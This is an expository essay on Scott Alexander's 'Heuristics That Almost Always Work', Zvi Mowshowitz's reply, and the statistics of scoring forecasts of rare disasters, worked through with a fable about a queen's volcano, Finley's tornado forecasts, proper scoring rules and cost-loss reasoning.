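# Scott Alexander's "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" and the forecasting of AI risk

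## What the essay argues

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 8 February 2022. The short essay is about experts who are nearly always right because they always predict that nothing will happen. Alexander claims that such experts add no information, and that people who treat agreement among them as evidence become overconfident.

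A heuristic is a simple rule that someone uses instead of examining a case fully. Many good heuristics rest on a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a class of similar cases. If one in a thousand noises outside a shop at night comes from a burglar, a guard who blames every noise on the wind will be right 999 times in a thousand. A forecaster can make two kinds of error, a false alarm (a warning with no event after it) or a miss (an event with no warning before it). Someone who never gives a warning raises no false alarms but misses every event.

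### The stories

Alexander makes his case through seven short fables. In one, a security guard works in a building that almost nobody wants to rob. At first he checks every noise, but it is always the wind, so he eventually starts assuming it is and stops checking. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but he is no longer useful, and his employer could replace him with a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". The rock stands for any rule that gives the same answer whatever the evidence.

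Alexander imagines a futurist who reads press releases about world-changing inventions and replies to each that nothing will change. Alexander supposes that this futurist ends up with the best accuracy scores in his field, though that would depend on the scoring method.

In the longest fable, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Faint changes in the colour of the lava and the smell of the sulphur precede an eruption, so she founds a learned society to watch for them. Some members try honestly, while others belong to a cult that consults a rock bearing the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Now and then an honest member reports that the lava looks odd, the queen panics, and nothing happens. She punishes the member who raised the alarm, grumbles at the colleagues who said they weren't sure, and promotes the cultists, who were confident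 and correct. After five hundred years, only cultists are left in the society. When the lava and sulphur change and the ground shakes, they consult their rock again, and the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

The remaining cases are a doctor who tells every patient that nothing is wrong, a skeptic who debunks whatever sounds strange, an interviewer who hires based only on college and experience, and a weatherman in a port town who never forecasts a hurricane.

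### The argument in steps

Alexander doesn't number his premises, and he leaves the last of them mostly implicit, but the argument seems to run like this:

1. Some rules of the form "it's nothing" are right about 99.9% of the time.
2. The exceptions matter enough that people hire experts to spot them.
3. The rule is so hard to beat that experts come to follow it privately, while claiming subtler methods in public.
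4. Employers and audiences reward the experts who follow it, because those experts hardly ever look wrong.
5. Listeners take each expert's "no" as a fresh piece of evidence.

If all of this is true, the experts are no more useful than the rule, and people who listen to them are more confident than the rule justifies.

Alexander offers three possible explanations for why experts drift towards the rock's answer. They may just be stupid or lazy. They may feel social pressure, since getting something wrong that even a rock would have got right is more humiliating than missing a subtle danger that all their colleagues missed too. Or employers may select for them, because false alarms are more common than misses, though less important, so people who never raise one seem more accurate over any period an employer is likely to look at. The selection explanation is the most interesting because it doesn't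 require bad faith. A society of vulcanologists could fill up with people who sincerely doubt every warning sign because of their temperament.

The rule can still be a good one. Alexander tells readers with a weakness for ridiculous-sounding ideas to cherish the skeptic's rock, but he objects to paying someone to stand beside it and read it out. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, which describes how he gave away $1.5 million after sifting 656 applications, he admits that attempts to beat such rules mostly fail. He also uses a few himself when out of his depth, such as the rule that no new social network will kill Facebook. But he thinks a grantmaker who funds only prestigious people whom other prestigious people like is another rock. Anyone who runs a grants programme because they think they judge proposals well is claiming to do better than that.

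### Two harms, and some arithmetic

Alexander names two harms. Everyone wastes time and money on experts who do no work. Worse, the experts create false confidence. Suppose the rule alone justifies 99.9% confidence that nothing will happen. A listener then consults several experts, who each claim to have additional evidence, and becomes 99.999% confident. But the experts used only the rule the listener already had, so the listener's confidence should have stayed at 99.9%.

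The listener's move from 99.9% to 99.999% confidence that there will be no eruption is easiest to check in odds. The odds against an eruption rise from 999:1 to 99,999:1, a factor of about 100. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence multiplies these odds by how likely the evidence is if there will be no eruption, divided by how likely it is if there will be one. The move therefore requires evidence that is about 100 times more likely in a year without an eruption than in a year with one.

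Three experts could together supply the factor of about 97 if each one's "no" were worth a factor of about 4.6 (4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 97) and their mistakes were independent, so that one expert's oversight didn't make the others' more likely. Reaching 4.6 is hard. An expert who raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet cases would have to catch nearly four in five real disasters. She would then say "no" in 99% of quiet cases and 21.5% of dangerous ones, and 0.99 divided by 0.215 is about 4.6. An expert who always says "no" does so in 100% of both, which gives a factor of 1, so that expert's answer provides no evidence.

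| What each of the three experts does | Factor per expert | Factor for all three | Justified confidence that nothing will happen | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 78.5% of disasters, 1% false alarms | 4.6 | about 97 | 99.999% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Catches half of disasters, 1% false alarms | 2.0 | about 7.8 | 99.987% | about 1 in 7,800 |
| Always says "no" | 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

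Adding more experts of the last kind changes nothing, because each contributes a factor of 1, and a thousand such factors still multiply to 1. A queen who is 99.999% sure she is safe when she should be 99.9% sure underestimates her danger a hundredfold, even though the two figures look nearly the same.

Alexander calls this a false consensus "via information cascade", which is a slightly loose use of the term. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person does best to ignore her own private information because what she has seen others do outweighs it. In the simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. If the first two adopt, the third should too, even when her own evidence points the other way, and after that nobody's choice reveals anything about what they privately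 know. The queen's cultists copy a rock rather than one another, so they would agree even if they never heard each other's answers. The result for the queen is much the same, since their answers contain no private knowledge. But Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile and that a small amount of new information can dislodge people from one, whereas the cultists don't change their answer even after an earthquake.

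The microgrants post gives an example closer to the textbook case. An applicant wins a grant partly because two other grantmakers have approved, and then tells the next grantmaker that three have approved.

### Black swans

Alexander added a note replying to readers who asked whether he was just describing Nassim Taleb's black swan, a rare event of huge consequence that past experience gave people no reason to expect. He agrees that black swans are good examples of what he means, but his heuristics also include "hire the person from the top college" and "believe experts". A high-school dropout who turns out to be a better employee than a Harvard graduate isn't really a black swan. Alexander argues that the existence of experts who use a heuristic predictably makes everyone else overconfident in it.

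The distinction is sound. The queen misjudges how much evidence her advisers' agreement provides. She can imagine an eruption, since everyone on the volcanic island knows that eruptions happen and roughly how often. The arithmetic above doesn't include the severity of the event, so the result would be the same if eruptions did only trivial damage.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, responded at length in *Rock is Strong* (2022), which goes through the fables one at a time. Some of his objections are much more serious than others.

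Mowshowitz very much doubts that the heuristics are right 99.9% of the time. Alexander has his skeptic make one mistake, about fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that some doctors tried against Covid-19. One mistake at 99.9% accuracy implies a thousand verdicts, or about ten years of writing two columns a week. A rule against perpetual-motion machines never fails because they are physically impossible, but an existing drug could work on a new virus, and Mowshowitz isn't sure the skeptic would be right even 90% of the time on claims like that. He has similar doubts about the futurist, whose rule would have done badly on cryptocurrency and on the state of democracy in Hungary.

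Mowshowitz is probably right about the figure, but false confidence doesn't depend on it. If a rule is right 90% of the time, the odds in its favor are 9 to 1. A listener who again credits three rock-followers with a combined factor of 100 raises those odds to 900 to 1, or about 99.9%, and so puts the danger at about 1 in 900 when it is really 1 in 10. Mowshowitz calls the 90% case the scarier one. The lower figure does weaken the premise that the rule is hard to beat, because a rule that fails one time in ten gives a diligent expert regular chances to outperform a lazy one.

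A related objection is that simple-sounding rules take skill to apply. The rule "Your ridiculous-sounding idea is wrong" doesn't help someone who can't tell which ideas sound ridiculous in the relevant way. So an expert who follows the rule is also confirming that the case belongs to the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. Unlike a rock with the rule written on it, an expert can also notice obvious exceptions. Mowshowitz's guard would get up if he heard things being smashed, and his doctor would refer a patient with a giant growth on the nose.

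This does affect the central claim, because it means that a real expert's "no" is some evidence against the event, though it isn't obvious how much. Suppose that half of all robberies are loud enough to rouse the guard and that he never raises a false alarm. His silence then doubles the odds that there is no robbery, which raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.95%. Two more guards like him would wake for the same loud robberies and sleep through the same quiet ones, so the silence of all three justifies only the same small update as the silence of one.

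Mowshowitz's favourite objection is about what the experts are for. He guesses that the guard's main task is to let robbers, staff and the insurance company know that there is a guard. Patients visit the doctor largely for reassurance, and he reckons she provides it very efficiently, with about 160,000 consultations over forty years and three missed cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. He thinks the vulcanologists' rock really reads "TELL THE QUEEN THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen stopped getting warnings because she punished them, and this would have happened however accurate the rule was.

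If that is how such jobs work, the money isn't wasted, or at least not in the way Alexander thinks, and the premise that people hire experts to find exceptions is false for several of his cases. But this doesn't answer the charge of false confidence. Mowshowitz concedes that the doctor's trick stops working once everybody knows that she says the same thing to everyone. Her patients feel better because they believe she would have told them if something were wrong, a belief that Alexander says is unjustified. The point about the queen's incentives also mostly helps Alexander, because those incentives give experts another reason to converge on "no", even where the rule isn't very good.

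The most direct objection to the central claim is that a careful listener already allows for all this. Someone who knows of a very accurate rule should also notice that experts tend to agree with it, and so should barely update when they do. Mowshowitz adds that an expert who volunteers that there is no danger may even leave him less confident of safety, because the need to say so is itself informative. In the 90% case he would update substantially, because the experts have at least confirmed the reference class. He thinks that if people update too much, it is mostly their own fault.

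The two writers largely agree about what a listener ought to do. They disagree about what listeners actually do, and neither offers data, only fables in one case and introspection in the other. Alexander's experts hide their rule behind talk of statistical models and barometric pressure, so the listener can't simply look up whether they share one. She can still allow for the possibility, and even a small suspicion greatly weakens their agreement as evidence. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that her three advisers are the excellent independent experts in the top row of the table, and 10% likely that all three are reading from the rock. Their unanimous "no" is then worth a factor of about 9, rather than the 97 it would be with full trust, and her confidence should go no higher than 99.989%. At a 50% suspicion the factor falls to about 2. It is hard to know how suspicious to be, because on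 an ordinary day the queen hears the same answer from a vulcanologist who has been up to the crater and a cultist who has been to see the rock.

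## Why track records favour forecasters who always say no

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes. He said, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured a tornado in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. In July he published his record, which showed accuracy generally above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) adds up the results for all the districts and months.

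| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

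Yet Finley clearly had some skill, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his all-clears. He lost to the rock because a warning improves a forecaster's accuracy only if it is more likely than not to be right. His 100 warnings were right 28 times and wrong 72 times, which left him 44 correct answers behind the rock. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore does best never to warn of a disaster that has less than a 50% chance of happening, and nearly every rare disaster worth warning about falls below that threshold.

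Finley's critics devised better measures, now called skill scores. Gilbert ignored the cases where Finley correctly forecast no tornado, and adjusted for lucky hits. A hundred warnings scattered at random would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted this number from Finley's 28 hits and from the 123 cases with a forecast tornado, a real one or both, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (54.9%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm (2.6%) to get 0.523. On Peirce's interpretation, Finley did as well as someone who consults an infallible source 52% of the time and guesses at random otherwise.

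The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gives Finley's forecasts a score of 0.142. He later also corrected Finley's plain accuracy for chance and got 0.355. Murphy reports that Doolittle thought little of such percentages, and said the correction "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

A forecaster who always says no scores exactly zero on Gilbert's measure, Peirce's measure and Doolittle's corrected accuracy, so all three reveal the lack of skill. But Finley's record included 51 tornadoes in three months, and Peirce's measure is undefined until at least one event has happened, because it divides by the number of events.

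### Scoring probabilities

Finley could only say yes or no. A forecaster who can say "9%" doesn't have to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a miss, but her forecasts need a different kind of score. MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the two most common scores in elementary terms. Here both are penalties, so lower is better.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The worst possible score is 1. A 9% forecast scores 0.09² = 0.0081 if the event doesn't happen and 0.91² ≈ 0.83 if it does.

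The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives an event a 9% chance scores 0.094 if it doesn't happen and 2.4 if it does. Someone who gives it a 0% chance scores a perfect zero if it doesn't happen and infinity if it does.

Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Plain accuracy doesn't have this property, as Finley's case shows.

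### The volcano, scored

The queen's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Suppose the lava changes in 1% of years, and this change precedes 90% of eruptions. Over 100,000 years, the change would appear about 1,000 times and there would be about 100 eruptions, 90 of them after the change. An honest forecaster who checks the lava should therefore put the chance of an eruption at 9% (90 in 1,000) in years when she sees the change, and at about 0.01% (10 in 99,000) in other years.

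If the queen insisted on a yes or no, the reader would be in Finley's position. She would be right 99.1% of the time if she warned after every sign, while the rock would be right 99.9% of the time, and a longer track record would not reverse that order. She could outscore the rock if she were allowed to give probabilities instead.

In *A prediction tournament paradox* (2021), the statistician David Aldous splits a forecaster's expected squared error into two parts. One is unavoidable and equals p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The other is the square of the difference between the forecast and p. The reader always gives the true probability, so she has only the unavoidable part, which averages 0.00092 a year. The rock has that part too, but in the 1% of years with a sign it says 0% when the true probability is 9%. This adds 0.09² in those years and raises its average to 0.00100.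 The table also includes a second rock that gives the base rate every year.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Logarithmic score in an eruption year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (9% after the sign, 0.01% otherwise) | 0.00092 | 0.0040 | 2.4 with the sign, 9.2 without |
| Rock that says 0% | 0.00100 | infinite | infinite |
| Rock that says 0.1% | 0.00100 | 0.0079 | 6.9 |

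The reader is the best forecaster on either score, but the queen probably won't live to find out. A century passes without an eruption about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and in every such century the rock's constant forecast of 0% gets a perfect Brier score, while the reader loses 0.0081 for each false sign and a tiny amount for each ordinary year. The logarithmic score doesn't help the queen, because it also gives the rock a perfect record until the volcano erupts.

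To beat the rock, the reader needs an eruption that follows a sign. In that year she scores 0.83 and the rock scores 1, and the difference offsets what she loses on 21 false signs. She can expect only about ten false signs for each such eruption, so she comes out ahead in the long run. But even over the five hundred years of Alexander's fable, there is a 61% chance of no eruption at all. She needs roughly ten thousand years to have a 95% chance of leading the rock on the Brier score. A queen who promotes whoever has the best record will therefore usually promote cultists, even if she uses a proper score, calculates it correctly and never punishes anyone for a false alarm.

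Seismologists have the same shortage of events, and they partly make up for it by forecasting many places at once. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works through a case with 10,000 map cells. One forecaster gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gives it a third of that. A statistical test favours the higher forecast if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, the lower one if fewer than two do, and neither otherwise. If 0.1% is exactly right, about ten cells will have an earthquake, and the test will favour neither forecast about four times in five.

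It takes much less time to identify the better forecaster when the events are more ordinary. MacKay considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points out on questions with a true probability of 50%. Over 100 questions, that forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

### Does the futurist win?

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about how well a futurist would score by saying that nothing will ever change. In Alexander's essay, the futurist ends up with the best Brier scores and the most "Bayes points", presumably some kind of logarithmic score. Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist's Brier score will get much worse and he will lose all his Bayes points at the first real surprise.

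Suppose the futurist answers 1,000 questions, giving every change a one in a million chance, and one of the changes happens. His Brier penalties add up to about 1.000, and those of a rival who gives the correct 0.1% each time add up to 0.999. In practice, nobody would notice the difference. On the logarithmic score, the futurist does much worse, with a total penalty of 13.8 against the rival's 7.9. If he had said 0% each time, his logarithmic penalty would be infinite, and no later forecasts could make up for it.

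Mowshowitz is right about the logarithmic score once a surprise has happened. Alexander is right about both scores before then, and often about the Brier score afterwards too, because of how the Brier score treats small probabilities. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Stephen Jewson compares forecasts of 0% and 1 in 400 for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, even though it calls the event impossible and 1 in 400 is a decent estimate of such a small chance. Serafini and colleagues show that, for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. Futurists who get excited by press releases surely overshoot by more than that, so Alexander's futurist could keep beating them on the Brier score even after a few surprises.

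Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. This seems too strong, since on average nobody can beat an honest forecaster who knows the true probability, and the odd results arise only when both forecasters are wrong. Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are used for, and that the logarithmic score may be right where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

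The more questions a futurist answers, the sooner he is likely to be wrong if he always says no. A vulcanologist answers only one question a year. A futurist who comments on 200 inventions and political upheavals a year, each with a 0.1% chance, will be wrong about once every five years, and more often if Mowshowitz is right that the true chances are higher. Under logarithmic scoring, always saying no is therefore a poor strategy over a futurist's career, though an excellent one over a vulcanologist's.

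### Overestimates that are hard to detect

A track record can also hide the opposite error, overestimating small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe two forecasters, F and G. F always knows and states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

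F and G differ on only 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point on each. The expected gap between their scores is therefore tiny, about one part in ten thousand on the logarithmic score and one in a million on the Brier score, while luck changes both scores a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks (very unlikely events with very large consequences) is "simply empirically undetectable".

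That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck then comes from events on which neither has made a mistake. MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events, and instead compares forecasters on the same questions. If F and G answer the same questions, the luck cancels wherever they agree. With everything else unchanged, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either score, and only the 1,000 or so on which F and G disagree affect the comparison.

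A cruder check can work even faster. Suppose G keeps saying 1% about independent events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no events in 300 forecasts, so a run like that would cast doubt on G's number. "Undetectable" is therefore too strong for a forecaster who makes hundreds of small-risk forecasts that resolve soon, though it is about right for someone who makes only a handful or whose forecasts won't resolve for decades.

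Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the infinite penalty for a wrong 0% pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Under any proper score, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best to say about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. This isn't obviously a distortion, because if both possibilities are equally likely, 0.5% is the correct probability of the event. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that what people mean by a "true belief" may be closer to the median of their range than to the mean, and for someone this unsure the two can be very far apart.

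### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Most people don't score forecasts, and only ask who predicted a disaster after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this practice rewards people who always predict calamity. If the queen graded her advisers only in years when the volcano erupted, the best grade would go to someone who had put the chance of an eruption at 99% every year.

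Their simulation shows that the problem extends beyond such cranks. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The ideal forecaster states the predictable part. Another forecaster ignores it and always gives the long-run average, and an extremist states the predictable part plus 2.5 every time. The table gives the average size of each forecaster's errors.

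| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all the outcomes, but the best on the largest 5%. Chance usually helps push outcomes into that group. An honest forecast could not have included that push, but the extremist's constant exaggeration happens to make up for it. His advantage disappears when chance plays only a small part, so the problem mainly affects forecasts of things that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises.

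Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, as one example. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. According to Serafini and colleagues, calculations for the days before the earthquake put the chance of one above magnitude 5.5 in the area at around 1 in 1,000. Anyone who had announced that figure would have looked foolish afterwards, even if the calculation was sound.

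Keeping all the cases but giving the extreme ones more weight in the average makes the score improper, Lerch and colleagues explain, so forecasters do best by exaggerating the chance of extremes. They recommend weighted proper scoring rules instead. One such rule turns a forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the outcome will exceed 1, 2 or 3. It calculates a Brier score for every question in every case, and gives more weight to the questions about high thresholds. A forecaster who predicts calamity is then penalised whenever the outcome is ordinary. With all the weight on thresholds above the 95th percentile, the ideal forecaster scores 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

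The forecasters are back in the right order, though the ideal one scores only slightly better than one who knows nothing about the particular case. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score often distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones at least as well as the weighted rules did. An eruption either happens or doesn't, so there is only one question to weight, and the remedy amounts to counting the quiet years as well.

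*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy 2023) recommends a simpler check, grouping cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. On the island, the queen would collect all the years in which the reader said 9% and see whether about 9% of them ended in an eruption. The check is fair to everyone, including the cultists. But the sign appears about once a century, so collecting a hundred such years would take her about ten thousand years.

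## What a warning of a rare disaster is worth

None of these scores depends on what the queen does with a forecast. Suppose an eruption causes her island a loss of 1,000 units, and an evacuation averts the whole loss but has its own cost. As before, the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 a year overall, and 9% in the 1% of years when the lava changes.

If the queen follows the rock, she never evacuates and loses 1,000 once in a thousand years, an average of 1 a year. If she follows the sign, she evacuates in 1% of years and loses 10 each time, an average of 0.1 a year. One eruption in ten gives no sign, which adds another 0.1 a year.

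| Cost of one evacuation | Yearly cost of following the rock | Yearly cost of following the sign | Yearly cost of always evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 100 |

The break-even cost is 90, because a 9% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 90. In general, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would avert multiplied by the probability of the disaster. If evacuating averted only half the loss, because it saved the people but not the buildings, the break-even cost would fall to 45.

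The sign is therefore useful only if an evacuation costs between about 0.01% and 9% of the loss. If it costs more, the queen should never evacuate, and if it costs less, nobody should live on the island. By the same rule, Sergeant Finley's forecasts were useful. The chance of a tornado was 0.9% after an all-clear and 28% after a warning, so his forecasts helped anyone whose precautions cost between 0.9% and 28% of what a tornado would destroy.

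Precautions can also kill people. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that if a nursing home evacuates before a hurricane, some residents will almost surely die who would have lived if they had stayed. Suppose an eruption would kill 1,000 of the queen's subjects if they stayed, and each evacuation kills ten. Evacuating on the sign is right, since it saves 90 lives on average and kills ten people. But there is a 91% chance that no eruption follows, and after ten deaths in an unneeded evacuation, the queen may well prefer to rely on the rock.

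### The weatherman and the doctor

In *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz uses similar reasoning to defend the weatherman who never forecast a hurricane. Cancelled voyages are expensive, and he guesses that when other weathermen raised the alarm, the chance of a hurricane was only 2%. He concedes that if it was 20%, the weatherman deserved to lose his job. If staying in port costs 5% of what a hurricane would destroy, sailing is the right decision when the chance of a hurricane is 2%, but badly wrong when it is 20%.

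Mowshowitz prefers the lower figure because the town prospered and its businessmen, journalists and politicians stood by the weatherman after the ships sank. This is weak evidence, because a town that ignores a 20% risk also prospers until the hurricane comes, and only the survivors could judge the weatherman afterward.

Mowshowitz also argues that some warnings have negative value. This can't happen in the simple model, since a port that should act only above 5% can ignore a 2% warning. It can happen if people can't ignore warnings, and he thinks they often can't. His example is that airline passengers took off their shoes for a decade after one shoe bomber. But a weatherman who always says no keeps the town from overreacting to a 2% risk and also hides the 20% risks.

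The defence of the doctor doesn't excuse her for no longer pressing on patients' stomachs. Mowshowitz divides her 160,000 consultations by the two treatable cancers she missed, and gets 80,000 consultations per life saved. If a life is worth $10 million, checking everyone is worthwhile only if each check costs less than $125, including the harm from needless treatment. Many tests would cost more than that, but pressing on a stomach wouldn't.

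But the 80,000 figure applies only if the doctor can't tell which patients are more likely to have cancer. Examining them is valuable because it helps her choose whom to test. Suppose that 1% of consultations reveal a worrying sign, and that both treatable cancers are among them. She would then need to order 1,600 sets of tests, or 800 per life saved, and each set could cost up to $12,500 and still be worthwhile.

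Mowshowitz accepts that the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for something that could kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or unsafe artificial general intelligence. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies an expensive precaution. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) warn in *False Dichotomy Alert* that unless people have a way to dismiss implausible stories, anyone with a worst-case scenario and a vocal following gets a veto over any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

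Tetlock and colleagues want forecasters to estimate probabilities and policymakers to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. They illustrate the trade-off with rough figures for superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. To catch half of all events, a superforecaster has to accept false alarms in 16% of cases where no event occurs, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. Catching 84% of events raises those rates to 50% and 67%.

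This is a real advantage on tournament questions, which the organisers chose to have probabilities between 10% and 90%, but it would be nearly useless on the volcano. A warning from someone who catches half of eruptions and gives false alarms in 16% of quiet years would raise the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The lava sign is much better because it gives a false alarm in less than 1% of quiet years. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly.

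### Yes/no forecasts and real losses

In the example so far, every eruption does the same damage, but real disasters vary enormously in size. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", forecasts or bets with a yes/no result, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can vary in size. They argue that most real-world exposures are vanilla, and that these are sensitive to black swans and model errors, while binaries are largely immune.

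In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who angers his boss by predicting that the market will rise while betting that it will fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, it will probably rise, but a bet on a fall earns 1.1% on average.

The difference is greatest for quantities with fat tails, where extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the average. With thin tails, values above a very high threshold are on average only slightly above it. With the fat tails Taleb has in mind, their average is a fixed multiple of the threshold, α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly large values become rarer.

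One of his illustrations uses α = 1.15, which gives a multiple of about 7.7. If eruption costs followed this pattern from a minimum of 1,000, half the eruptions would cost less than about 1,830, but the average cost would be about 7,700. The queen should then be willing to pay up to about 690, instead of 90, for an evacuation when the sign appears. The probability of an eruption and every forecaster's score would not change.

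A good record on yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can protect anyone from large losses, and Taleb thinks it may even be a bad sign under some distributions. The difference between predicting whether a disaster will happen and predicting how much damage it will do matters less when the loss has a maximum that the disaster is likely to reach. The volcano in the fable kills everyone, so the queen mostly needs to know whether it will erupt.

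Taleb and Tetlock later took opposite sides over forecasting tournaments. Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that pretends to measure tail risk. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to short-range questions. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk, and that tournaments are incompatible with methods such as extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and rare observations.

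The queen needs both the probability of an eruption and the size of the loss, so each side has part of what she needs. But Tetlock and colleagues seem right that their critics can't do without probabilities. Taleb's side admits that some risk claims are frivolous, and identifying those requires some idea of how likely each risk is. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. By the queen's rule, that rise would have justified every precaution that cost between 1% and 10% of the loss it would avert.

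### How much credit a false alarm should cost

Even an honest reader of the lava raises mostly false alarms, so the queen should trust her only a little less after each one. Suppose the queen thinks it equally likely that the reader is right, and an eruption has a 9% chance of following the sign, or that the sign means nothing and the chance is still 0.1%. One false alarm should lower her confidence in the reader from 50% to about 48%, and ten should lower it to 28%. If an eruption followed the next sign, her confidence should rise to 97%, because an eruption is 90 times as likely if the reader is right.

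Alexander makes a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). Some people worried that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if the United States gave Ukraine too many new arms, and after each safe delivery, commentators declared them wrong. Alexander compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% probability after three safe deliveries. Lowering that probability to 5% would take about 146 safe deliveries.

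A forecaster who puts the chance of the event at 90% should lose credibility much faster, since three safe outcomes in a row have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if she is right. Alexander imagines someone who gives equal weight to a theory that the chance is 90% and a theory that it is near zero, and so puts the overall chance at 45%. After three safe outcomes, that figure should fall to 0.09%.

Alexander also thinks some warnings are worth listening to after repeated false alarms because the danger grows. In his main example, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient is fine each time, decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the safe doses didn't show that the next one would be safe.

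The doctor can even lose credibility while the risk of the next dose increase rises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug becomes lethal at one of the next ten increases, each equally likely, and a 50% chance that all ten are harmless. The first increase has a 5% chance of killing the patient. After nine safe increases, the chance that any of the ten is lethal has fallen from 50% to 9%, but that whole 9% now falls on the tenth increase, which makes it nearly twice as risky as the first.

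Alexander doesn't want this to excuse every alarmist. His counterexample is Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. A dictatorship doesn't become more likely with each election, so he would start with a fixed chance per term and change it only on new evidence. If Penny claims special knowledge and then discredits herself, he would return to his original estimate.

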